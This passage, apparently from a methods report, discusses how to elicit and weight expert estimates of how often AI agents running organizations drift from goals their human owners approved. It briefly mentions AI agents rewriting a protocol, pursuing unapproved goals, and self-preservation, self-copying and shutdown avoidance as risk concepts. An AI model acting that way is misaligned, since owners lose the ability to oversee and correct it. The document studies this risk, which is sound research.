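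The tournament also offers a partial test of whether accuracy on short-run questions helps to settle disagreements about long-run risks, and in this case it did not help. Participants' short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of various long-run risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had consistently expected more or less risk than the others, that would have been a reason to move everyone's estimates in that direction.

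This result suggests that a drift panel's calibration scores might not resolve the main disagreement. If high scores are as common among people who expect 5 drifted organizations per 1,000 as among those who expect 200, the weights will depend largely on who happened to be on the panel. The result does not prove that forecasting skill fails to transfer, because nobody yet knows who did better on the long-run questions. The most and least accurate groups also differed by only 0.18 standard deviations in short-run accuracy, which makes any correlation harder to find.

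Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such algorithms. An analyst choosing questions for a drift panel should therefore check how accurate it would be to copy last year's figure.

### Can anyone be an expert on rare risks?

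Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, raise a more basic objection from safety science. They argue that only past performance can show who estimates risks well, and that rare accidents give too few chances to measure it. People learn to estimate well when they soon find out how wrong they were. Some safety standards set failure rates so low that nobody could demonstrate that a system meets them, so the engineers who estimate these rates never get that feedback.

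Experts may have only a small advantage over lay people, even on familiar risks. Rae and Alexander cite a study in which insurance underwriters estimated death rates of the kind they saw at work and did only slightly better than lay people. On unfamiliar questions, specialist knowledge can make experts more confident without making them more accurate. Rae and Alexander give most credit to experts who understand a specific causal mechanism, such as how a fire spreads, and nobody yet understands drift that well.

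Rae and Alexander describe a dispute about the classical model. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that its calibration questions mainly test skill at expressing uncertainty. Someone who knows little about a subject but chooses sensible ranges can outscore an overconfident specialist, and Bolger and Rowe see no reason why this advantage should carry over to the target question. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and he sees no reason why good calibration should not carry over. Each side places the burden of proof on the other, and Rae and Alexander note that 25 years of debate had not settled the matter.

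For drift, the test seems more useful for finding bad estimates than good ones. If an auditor's 90% ranges miss six out of ten answers about audits, there is little reason to trust their narrow range for drift, a less familiar subject. But an auditor whose ranges contain nine out of ten answers may still know nothing about drift, which is another reason to be wary of giving very different weights to experts who pass.

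Testing can also improve the experts' answers. Rae and Alexander report that people become less overconfident when they practise on sample tasks and see their results. The analyst could hold a practice round of unscored questions and show the experts how often the correct answers fell outside their ranges. These questions should cover subjects unrelated to the scored questions, so that the practice answers don't help the experts with them.

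Rae and Alexander would prefer experts to describe risks instead of quantifying them. Descriptions of how drift might begin would help a panel, but they cannot replace the prior.

### Letting a later panel decide

Another approach is to score experts on how well they predict other experts' opinions. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, which randomly assigns accurate forecasters to separate teams and asks each team to predict the other's median answer. The teams learn their scores within days, even on questions that will take decades to resolve. Karger and colleagues call this a silver standard and would trust it only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict real outcomes. If two teams shared a mistaken belief about drift, they would both earn excellent scores.

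The Forecasting Research Institute used a related approach in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid" rather than moderate or slow. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this expected share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different quantity.

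The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far the probability of an outcome can differ from the probability that a panel will choose it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress had been rapid and 20% if it had not. For this expert, the probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

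The question LEAP actually asked was harder to answer because it asked for a share of panel members, which is not a probability. Suppose the same expert expects 90% of the members to choose "rapid" if progress has been rapid, and 20% otherwise. If the scoring rule penalizes squared errors, as LEAP's did, the best answer is the mean, 36%. If it penalizes absolute errors, the best answer is the median, 20%. Probably few respondents worked this out while reading a question more than three pages long, and at least one later said he had misread it.

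The institute corrected its wording but defended the question. Researchers can score the answers in 2030, whereas people may still disagree then about how fast AI has progressed. The institute also trusts the panel as a whole more than it trusts any one member. These are fair reasons to include such a question, but as titotal suggests, it should accompany a direct question about what the expert believes.

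The distortion could be larger for drift because drift may be rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a later panel would recognize 80% of drifted organizations but would also misclassify 2% of sound ones as drifted. An expert who believes that 5 in 1,000 organizations drift should predict that the panel will report about 24, made up of 4 drifted organizations and about 20 sound ones. An expert who believes that 200 in 1,000 drift should predict 176. Their predictions differ by a factor of only about 7, although their beliefs differ by a factor of 40. An analyst who treated the first expert's prediction as a drift rate would overstate that expert's prior almost fivefold.

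### Honesty on the target question

The classical model's scoring rule rewards honesty only on questions whose answers become known. An expert who works for a company that sells monitoring tools could answer all 15 calibration questions honestly, earn a high weight and then exaggerate the rate of drift without penalty. Hanea and Nane mention mixing calibration and target questions in random order, and note that experts may not recognize predictions as test questions. Mixing the questions would help little here, since everyone on the panel will recognize the one about drift.

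The analyst can pair the question about drift with one that will eventually have an answer, such as how many confirmed cases of drift a named regulator will report by the end of 2028. If the analyst promises to publish each expert's score, experts who exaggerate put their reputations at some risk. An expert could still reconcile a high rate of drift with few confirmed cases by claiming that investigators miss nearly all drift, so the panel should also estimate the probability of detection.

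## Whether performance weights beat equal weights and group discussion

Performance weights require calibration questions, which take effort to write and delay the result. They are therefore worth using only if they give better answers than simpler methods, such as giving every expert the same weight or letting the experts talk until they agree. Most of the evidence is about the comparison with equal weights, and it comes from panels that Cooke and his collaborators ran or collected.

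### Individual experts and their average

Colson and Cooke analyzed 33 panels from 2006 to March 2015. Of the 320 experts, 233 (73%) had calibration scores below 0.05; if all of them had been accurate, about 5% would have scored that low. About a fifth of the panels had no expert who scored above 0.05. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the collection to 49 panels and found that 383 of 516 experts (74%) scored below 0.05. Dependence between questions may account for some of these low scores.

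Although such experts are badly calibrated, their equal-weight average usually is not, because it covers everyone's ranges and so is wide enough to contain most of the true answers. The lowest calibration score of any equal-weight combination in the 33 panels was 0.04. The drawback is that the average is less precise. In the Great Lakes study, where performance weights kept only two of nine experts, the two methods gave similar medians, but the equal-weight 90% ranges were 34% wider on average.

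### Scoring the combinations

Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights on 45 panels, using the product of calibration and information as the score. Performance weights scored higher on 44 of them, all except a panel on ammonia. But the comparison used the same questions that had set the weights, and the classical model chooses its cut-off to maximize this product, so it was bound to do well.

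A fairer test would use the answers to the target questions once they are known. According to Colson and Cooke, researchers later collected those answers for only two of the 45 panels, and for none of the 33 more recent ones. Researchers usually use cross-validation instead, setting the weights with some of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight for setting weights and two for testing, and the researchers average the scores over all 45 splits.

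When Cooke and colleagues did this for the 49 panels, performance weights scored higher in 42. If the methods were equally good, the probability of performance weights scoring higher in 42 or more panels would be about 1 in 5.5 million. (The paper prints a smaller probability beside this result, but gives the correct one for the same count in a later test.) The calculation treats the panels as independent, although six of them concerned grants for enrolling children in health insurance. Even allowing for that, the result is strong evidence that performance weights tend to score higher.

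The product of the calibration and information scores was on average 1.63 times as high for performance weights as for equal weights. The whole advantage came from information, as the mean calibration score was lower for performance weights (0.43 compared with 0.54). Two test questions are too few to show reliably whether ranges are too narrow. A combination whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time would still catch both answers in about half of the tests. This matters for drift because the mean serves as the prior, and a range that is too narrow at the top leaves out the high rates that pull up the mean.

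The advantage was also larger in panels with at least one good expert. When the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the product was 2.1 times as high with performance weights, compared with 1.2 times in the other panels.

### How close the estimates came to the truth

The scores don't measure how far an estimate is from the true answer, so Cooke and colleagues also measured that distance for each method's single best estimate. They report improvements of 29%, 43% and 58% over the equal-weight average of the experts' medians. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each method to the invented panel.

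| Single estimate | Improvement on the baseline | Invented panel, drifted organizations per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average of the experts' medians | baseline | 85 |
| Median of the equal-weight combined distribution | 29% | 60 |
| Performance-weighted average of the experts' medians | 43% | 32 |
| Median of the performance-weighted combined distribution | 58% | 35 |

A 43% improvement means the baseline was typically 1.43 times as far from the truth as the performance-weighted estimate, so performance weights shortened the distance by about 30%. The 58% is for item weights, while the invented figures use ordinary weights.

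The 58% improvement overstates what calibration questions contribute. An analyst can gain 29% without them by combining the equally weighted distributions before taking the median, and performance weights improve on that by about 22% (1.58 divided by 1.29). The comparison also seems to use the same questions that set the weights, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

Averaging the experts' 5th and 95th percentiles is a worse shortcut than averaging their medians. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, a range both experts consider very unlikely. Colson and Cooke found that combinations made this way had calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 panels.

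### Skill or luck?

Performance weights make sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the experts on a panel, so that a scrambled expert might have one person's answer to the first question and another's to the next. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If differences in scores were only luck, the real panels should look like the scrambled ones. If a few experts are consistently good, scrambling should spread their answers around and leave hardly anyone with a good score.

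The real panel's average calibration score was above the median of its scrambled versions in 42 of the 49 panels. It was above their 95th percentile in 20 panels, compared with the two or three expected by chance. So the differences between experts persist across questions, at least within a panel. Cooke and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the panels could be exceptions.

This result doesn't refute equal weights, although they also argue that it does because scrambling leaves an equal-weight average unchanged. An analyst can accept that experts differ and still weight them equally, on the grounds that ten questions are too few to measure the differences precisely. The test also can't fully distinguish lasting overconfidence from one misjudged trend that affects all ten answers, because scrambling spreads the misses across the panel in both cases.

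### Objections and replies

The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected in 2008 that Cooke and Goossens had tested the method on the same questions that set its weights. His own test left out one question at a time. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) reports that performance weights gave more informative but less well-calibrated distributions than equal weights in Clemen's test. Cooke replied that this kind of test is biased. Leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises the expert's score on the others, so the expert gets more weight on the omitted question.

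The reply is correct, and leaving out two questions in ten must cause some of the same bias. But in the later cross-validation, performance weights still gave more information and slightly worse calibration, as Clemen had found. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the extra information is worth the loss of calibration.

Williams and colleagues also cite a 2009 analysis by Lin and Cheng, in which the two methods performed about equally well. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, found large discrepancies in an earlier analysis by Lin and Cheng. For a panel on space debris, for example, Lin and Cheng gave performance weights a combined score of 0.000006, but the published score was 0.25. This is a good reason to discount the earlier analysis, though it would be better if someone other than Cooke, the method's inventor, had checked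 it.

Another objection is that the scoring rule does not strictly reward honesty. Cooke replies that it does in the long run. An expert whose stated probabilities differ from their real beliefs should expect the test statistic to grow in proportion to the number of questions. It will eventually exceed any cut-off and reduce the expert's weight to zero, while an honest expert can still expect a positive weight.

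By a rough calculation, an expert who presents 80% ranges as 90% ranges on ten questions loses about a fifth of their expected calibration score. If their information score was about 1, the narrower ranges would raise it enough to roughly offset that loss. Few experts know their own calibration well enough to exploit this, but the scoring rule does little to discourage mild overconfidence.

The objection that results depend on the choice of questions is harder to answer. In the study of office rents, Cooke and Goossens removed the 16 calibration questions one at a time. The combination's scores barely moved, but in half the cases its distributions changed about as much as the experts differed from one another. The weights were even less stable in a 2018 panel on ice sheets. When Cooke and colleagues set them using 13 of the 16 questions at a time, eight of the 20 experts received some weight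 at least once, and seven of those eight received no weight in some runs and all of it in others.

Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights. That is much more reassuring for an agency that commissions dozens of panels than for someone who will have only one panel on drift. All of these tests also concern quantities that somebody eventually measured, so they cannot show how well either method estimates the rate of an event that nobody has observed.

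### Agreement through discussion

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the experts combine their judgments through discussion. A facilitator first trains them on a practice problem and asks about their expertise, evidence and possible conflicts of interest. Each expert then privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles, and the facilitator fits a distribution to each set of answers. The group sees these distributions, discusses the differences and agrees on one distribution for the group, which does not have to represent anyone's own view. The facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, which makes it easier for experts to concede a point.

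Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with equal weights and performance weights while planning a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Three specialists answered ten calibration questions alone and then as a group. For each question, the analysts based the performance weights on answers to the other nine.

| Method | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
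|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Performance weights | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The last two measures reward distributions that put a high probability density on the true answer, and SHELF did best on both. But the test was very small, with three experts and ten questions, and the group had an advantage because its members were answering for the second time. On two questions they moved closer to the truth after reconsidering the period the question covered. SHELF's distributions also tended to be the narrowest, which could reflect either shared knowledge or shared overconfidence.

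The most useful result for a drift panel is that four questions reduced one specialist's weight in the classical model from 45%, more than either colleague's, to zero. Those questions asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage, and the specialist's answers to them were far from everyone else's. The specialist's views moved closer to the others' in discussion, so a problem with the unit may have been partly to blame. The drift question also asks for a rate in an unfamiliar unit, and discussion could uncover this kind of mistake before an expert loses all their weight.

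### Delphi and IDEA in studies of AI risk

Delphi's anonymous written rounds are practical for much larger groups. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which used three rounds, put the probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5% on average (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The interval reflects how precisely the study measured the experts' average belief, so the true probability could lie far outside it if the experts share a mistake.

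The Delphi study cautions that its averages summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Its definition of catastrophe covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to institutions, so two experts who gave the same answer may have had different events in mind. Small changes to the definition could also move a risk across the 10% line that the study uses for comparison. The study is therefore a good survey of expert opinion, but its method is poorly suited to estimating a single rate.

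In the IDEA protocol, experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group and then answer alone again, and the analyst averages the second set. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used it to estimate how much AI helps criminals attack smaller firms with ransomware. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. In each round, an expert made about 50 estimates, giving for each a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Superforecasters led the discussion.

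The nine experts differed much more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on probabilities. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline in the briefing. Without calibration questions, the analysts could not tell whether such outliers were mistaken or the only ones who were right. Murray and colleagues advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions.

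*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper, describes an easy way to check whether experts read the material critically, which is a separate problem from how to combine their judgments. The analysts falsified three of 12 baseline probabilities and the reasons given for those three, then sent the full set to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. The check would be worth repeating with more than one expert.

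### Panels of language models

Human panels are slow, so Murray and colleagues used nine experts for one ransomware scenario and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimate AI's effect in the others. They gave the model five personas, such as a threat analyst and a malware specialist. On the scenario the experts had also assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the personas' answers varied less than the experts' did.

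*Scalable Delphi* tested simulated panels more widely. Their predictions of how often AI agents complete cybersecurity tasks correlated with the true success rates at 0.91 to 0.98 for the two leading models tested. But the panels were given other agents' results on the same tasks, and most of the accuracy disappeared when the researchers hid the agents' names. No comparable results on drift exist to give a panel. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

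The simulated panels' agreement with human experts was mixed. In an earlier study of malware development, two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by 5 points. For sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming, two simulated panels gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120.

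A more basic problem with simulated panels is that personas running on the same model give similar answers. In the ransomware study, their answers differed by 2.4 percentage points at first and by only 0.5 after they exchanged feedback. The same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points after feedback. An analyst who asked one model to play an auditor, an organizational scholar and an alignment researcher would therefore get nearly the same opinion three times, and would lose the disagreement that the panel is supposed to measure.

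Using AI systems as experts is also circular, because they would be estimating how often AI systems drift. A model that fails to detect one kind of drift while running an organization may also leave it out of its estimates. Those estimates would then be too low where drift is common, and calibration questions on other subjects would not reveal the error. Newer models will probably agree more closely with human experts, but the objection remains because nobody has been able to test the humans on drift. The same problem affects the four language models that Pinter asked about diverted computing capacity.

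Simulated panels are more useful for testing the questions. In the ransomware study, both simulated panels gave ransom estimates that were too low even compared with the baseline. Their written reasoning showed that this was because most of the simulated experts had multiplied the average payment by the share of victims who pay, although the question was meant to cover only victims who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's panel stayed within 6% of the human median. An analyst could use a simulated panel to look for similar ambiguities in the drift question before any human expert sees it.

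### A protocol for three professions

IDEA seems the best fit for a panel of auditors, organizational scholars and alignment researchers, provided the analyst adds calibration questions. The three professions use different units and picture different failures, so they need to question each other directly, which is harder in Delphi's written rounds. SHELF also allows direct questioning, but its single agreed distribution would hide any remaining disagreement between the professions. In IDEA, experts give their second answers privately, so any disagreement stays visible and the analyst can apply whatever weights the parties have accepted.

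The panel should give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles throughout, because IDEA lets experts choose their own confidence levels but the classical model can only score fixed percentiles. The experts should answer the calibration questions privately before the discussion, or their scores will partly measure whom they listened to. The facilitator should belong to none of the three professions, and could show the first estimates without names to reduce the influence of senior members. The analyst should publish both rounds of estimates, since a large shift after the discussion may mean that the experts cleared up a misunderstanding or that they gave in to a confident speaker.

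Supervising experts while they answer may also improve their judgments. Colson and Cooke report that experts in a set of World Health Organization panels, who answered remotely, did worse than those in the 33 panels, nearly all of which met in person. The remote format may not have been the cause, but interviewing experts in person or by video is a sensible precaution.

The panel needs several members from each profession. If 73% of experts score below 0.05, as in the past panels, and their scores are independent, then with four experts per profession there is only a 37% chance that every profession has at least one member above that level. Even with ten, the chance is 88%. A practice round might improve these odds, but performance weights could still give a whole profession almost no weight. The analyst should therefore publish the equal-weight result beside the performance-weighted one.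 In the invented panel, the prior is 10.1% with equal weights and 5.8% with performance weights. A manager who saw a gap that large could tell that the prior depends heavily on a few calibration questions.

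## Why alignment researchers, auditors and organizational scholars disagree

The weights determine how much each expert's answer counts, but a manager can't learn from them why the answers differ. Medians as far apart as the invented panel's might come from a misread question, which an analyst can fix in an afternoon, or from opposing beliefs about how organizations go wrong, which could persist through months of discussion. Each profession has learned from a different set of cases, and none of these sets is a fair sample of AI-run organizations.

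### Alignment researchers and tests built to provoke failure

Alignment researchers know how models behave, including in situations that few ordinary users would create. Many of their tests set up a conflict on purpose, as Shen and colleagues' did. Researchers who read such results all day may come to see failure as normal and overestimate drift. But they could also underestimate it. Most of the tests are short and many involve a single agent, so researchers rarely see a departure that takes months to spread through an organization.

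People who already expect AI to go wrong have more reason to become alignment researchers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, while academics gave 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The averages for "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" were 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71, in the same order. Field describes two clusters of belief, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship, so their averages are at best a rough guide to the profession.

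Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of the experts had a fair or good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and could arise because worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Field also randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, and their opinions barely changed. Short readings are a weak test, but the result gives little reason to expect that auditors would adopt the alignment researchers' prior after some background reading.

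### Auditors and the frauds that someone found

Auditors know how controls fail, how to draw conclusions from samples and what detected misstatements look like. Their experience leaves out undetected cases, which make up about two-thirds of frauds if Dyck and colleagues are right. Auditors also look mainly for errors large enough to matter to investors, so an organization that drifted while keeping accurate books could pass every audit. For both reasons, an auditor's prior may be too low. A forensic accountant's prior may be too high, because clients call one only when they already suspect something.

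Auditors have had little practice in stating base rates. In 1987, a US national commission on fraudulent financial reporting concluded that nobody could measure the frequency of such fraud precisely and that an estimate was unnecessary. *Auditors' Use of Base Rate Evidence* (Karayan, Burrowes and Hulme, 2014) describes how Joyce and Biddle tested auditors in 1981. They told the auditors that management fraud occurred in either 1% or 19% of companies, and that a test detected 80% of frauds. In some versions the test also gave a false alarm in 4% of honest companies, so its detection and false-alarm rates were the same as those of the invented drift alarm. By Bayes's rule, the probability of fraud after a positive test is then 17% with the lower base rate and 82% with the higher one. The auditors gave higher probabilities when the base rate was higher, but the difference was much smaller than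 Bayes's rule implies.

An auditor may therefore state a sensible prior and still misread an alarm, so the analyst should ask auditors only for the prior and do the multiplication for them.

Other research has found that auditors rely too much on base rates. Differences in wording may explain the conflict, but the evidence that wording matters is weak. Karayan and colleagues gave 50 auditors the same evidence in two forms, as the chance of a correct signal or the chance of a wrong one. In a case about an overdue customer debt, the average estimated probability that the accounts were overstated was 45% with the first wording and 37% with the second. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. In a second case, about obsolete stock, the wording made no clear difference.

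Kochetova-Kozloski, Messier and Eilifsen (2011), in *Improving Auditors' Fraud Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, found that 150 auditors came closer to Bayes's rule when they worked with frequencies, such as 10 companies in 1,000, than with probabilities. For fraud, frequencies helped most when the base rate was low. Asking for the number of drifted organizations per 1,000 therefore suits auditors, and it also suits the classical model.

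Irrelevant information is another hazard because it makes people's judgments less extreme. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) reports two experiments in which having auditors express their fraud judgments as frequencies reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. Frequencies helped most when the irrelevant information was favourable to the company, which is the kind a fraudster would supply. The agents of a drifted organization could also produce a lot of favourable information, so the evidence file should leave out anything irrelevant to drift. The paper cites earlier work in which audit managers and partners resisted irrelevant information better than less senior auditors, which is a reason to recruit them.

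Seniority does not seem to improve calibration. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that both junior and senior auditors were overconfident about errors when they reviewed colleagues' working papers. In *Auditor expertise and the estimation of dollar error in accounts* (1998), auditors who considered themselves more expert were more confident about their estimates but no more accurate. Tomassini and colleagues found in 1982 that auditors tended to be underconfident about account balances, so whether auditors are overconfident or underconfident may depend on the task. An analyst has to test an auditor's calibration because it cannot be inferred from rank or self-assurance.

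Auditors may also fail to use some of what they know. The Illinois News Bureau reports a study in which 31 very experienced auditors read chief executives' answers to financial analysts. The auditors could recognize deception but overlooked signs of it unless the researchers prompted them. A short list of ways organizations drift might similarly prompt the panel.

### Organizational scholars and histories of drift

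Organizational scholars have described several ways people in organizations depart from their instructions. Robert Merton's 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* explains goal displacement, in which a means becomes an end. Officials whose careers depend on following rules come to value the rules above the purpose they serve. The Stockholm café would be an example if avoiding waste had replaced profit as its AI manager's goal.

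Diane Vaughan introduced the concept of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). A group accepts a small breach of its standards, nothing bad happens, and the breach becomes the standard for judging the next one. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA had repeatedly accepted damage to the shuttle's booster seals because earlier flights had returned safely.

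Practical drift, a concept from Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000), is the gradual separation of everyday practice from written procedure. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work, which causes no trouble until the units have to act together and each assumes that the others still follow the original rules. Snook used the concept to explain how US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994. The agents that rewrote the protocol at Klous's company may have taken an early step toward practical drift.

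In the late 1980s, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast analyzed bureaucratic drift, in which an agency moves a policy towards its own preferences after the legislature has passed it. The change survives because the legislators can no longer agree on a correction. A divided board might give its agents the same freedom. But a departure counts under the model question only if the humans in charge would have ordered a stop, so a scholar thinking of bureaucratic drift may include cases that the question excludes.

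These histories show that the mechanisms exist, but not how often they occur. Scholars usually start from a disaster and work backwards, so they learn which warning signs came before it but not how many sound organizations had the same signs. That could make their priors too high.

A long dispute about accidents bears more directly on the base rate. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that even well-managed systems will inevitably have serious accidents if their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who developed high-reliability theory, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants that had very few serious accidents despite the danger. They attributed this record to backup systems, constant training and letting the person who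 knows most make urgent decisions.

A follower of Perrow would expect some drift in any organization of closely connected agents, whatever its owners do. A follower of the high-reliability school would expect the rate to range from almost zero to very high, depending on the owners' efforts. The two might still agree about the organizations in the model question. Drift that is "inevitable" in Perrow's sense can still be rare, and high-reliability organizations spend heavily on safety under close outside scrutiny. A firm whose owners read one monthly report written by agents is unlike them, so even an optimist from this school could give it a high rate.

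### How far experts can diverge

Studies of disagreement about AI risks other than drift show how far apart estimates can be.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. At the start, the median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% among the sceptics. The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic spent 80, and each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well. Yet the medians moved surprisingly little, to 20% and 0.12%, and still differed by a factor of more than 160. The organizers had chosen participants who disagreed strongly, so a typical panel would probably start closer together.

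Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions answerable by 2030 that would bring the groups together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The groups started from different assumptions. Many sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted real-world demonstrations.

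### Four sources of disagreement

On a drift panel, disagreement can come from at least four sources, each with its own remedy.

| Source | Invented example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different events in mind | A scholar counts departures that a divided board would tolerate | Reword the question |
| Different assumed conditions | An auditor assumes that someone checks the agents' messages | Ask the question under stated conditions |
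| Different evidence | A researcher has seen tests that the others have not | Share one evidence file |
| Different causal models | Two experts disagree about whether owners would notice a departure | Break the estimate into steps |

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast and to compare optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. Of these, 40.1% were about causes and effects, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts and 11.1% about values. Facts made up 38.6% of the premises, about twice their share of the root disagreements.

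Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but their review tested the extraction more than the classification of disagreements. Definitions account for only a few per cent of the root disagreements, but speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Definitions could matter more in disagreements about drift, which has no settled meaning outside a carefully worded question.

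Experts' answers can depend heavily on how the event is defined. In the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey LEAP, in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The same panel's median for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was lower by a factor of at least 12, at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A facilitator can find misunderstandings that remain after rewording a question by asking each expert to describe one case that barely counts as drift and one that just falls short.

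Estimates also depend heavily on the conditions experts assume. The median expert's probability of the larger catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two experts who accepted these figures would seem to disagree if one assumed slow progress and the other rapid progress without saying so.

Conditional questions can show whether people disagree because they make different assumptions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute that included eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. The median probability that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029 was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When the question assumed that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so different expectations about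 that condition explained most of the gap.

Assuming that AI progress had become three times as fast did not close the gap on every question. It remained for extreme events, such as global energy consumption halving or doubling in a year, to which the experts gave median probabilities above 18% and the superforecasters gave less than 0.5%. The condition was open to interpretation, since the experts generally took it to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on that. With so few respondents, these results are only suggestive. But if a gap persists under a clearly stated condition, the analyst should look for another cause.

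A shared evidence file takes little effort to assemble and is worth having, though the adversarial collaboration suggests that it may not change many minds. It could change more minds about drift than about existential risk, because much of the evidence on drift is private. Auditors have seen confidential client files, and alignment researchers have seen unpublished tests. Each expert could say which item in the file most affected their answer. If an auditor and a researcher name the same item but draw opposite conclusions from it, more evidence of that kind probably won't help them agree.

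### Breaking the estimate into steps

The remaining disagreements are about causes. An expert's single probability of drift combines beliefs about how drift begins, how it spreads and who stops it. Asking experts to estimate each step separately can show where they disagree.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six steps to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* compares his estimates with those of superforecasters. His overall estimate was 5% and theirs was 1%, even though the superforecasters were more pessimistic about the first three steps. For example, they gave a 58% chance that it would be difficult to make such AI safe, while Carlsmith gave 40%. They disagreed most about the fifth step, whether serious AI failures would grow until humanity lost power altogether,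 given the earlier steps. Carlsmith put this at 40% and the superforecasters at 5%, so further debate about how hard alignment is would not have addressed their main disagreement.

An expert can estimate the yearly base rate of drift by multiplying three estimates. The first is how often each year agents begin to follow a goal or rule that the humans in charge have not approved. The second is the share of those cases that change the organization's conduct so seriously that those humans would order a stop if they knew. The third is the share of those serious cases that last 90 days. The figures below are invented.

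| Step | Auditor | Alignment researcher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unapproved goal or rule appears during the year | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| If so, it seriously changes the organization's conduct | 25% | 50% | 2 |
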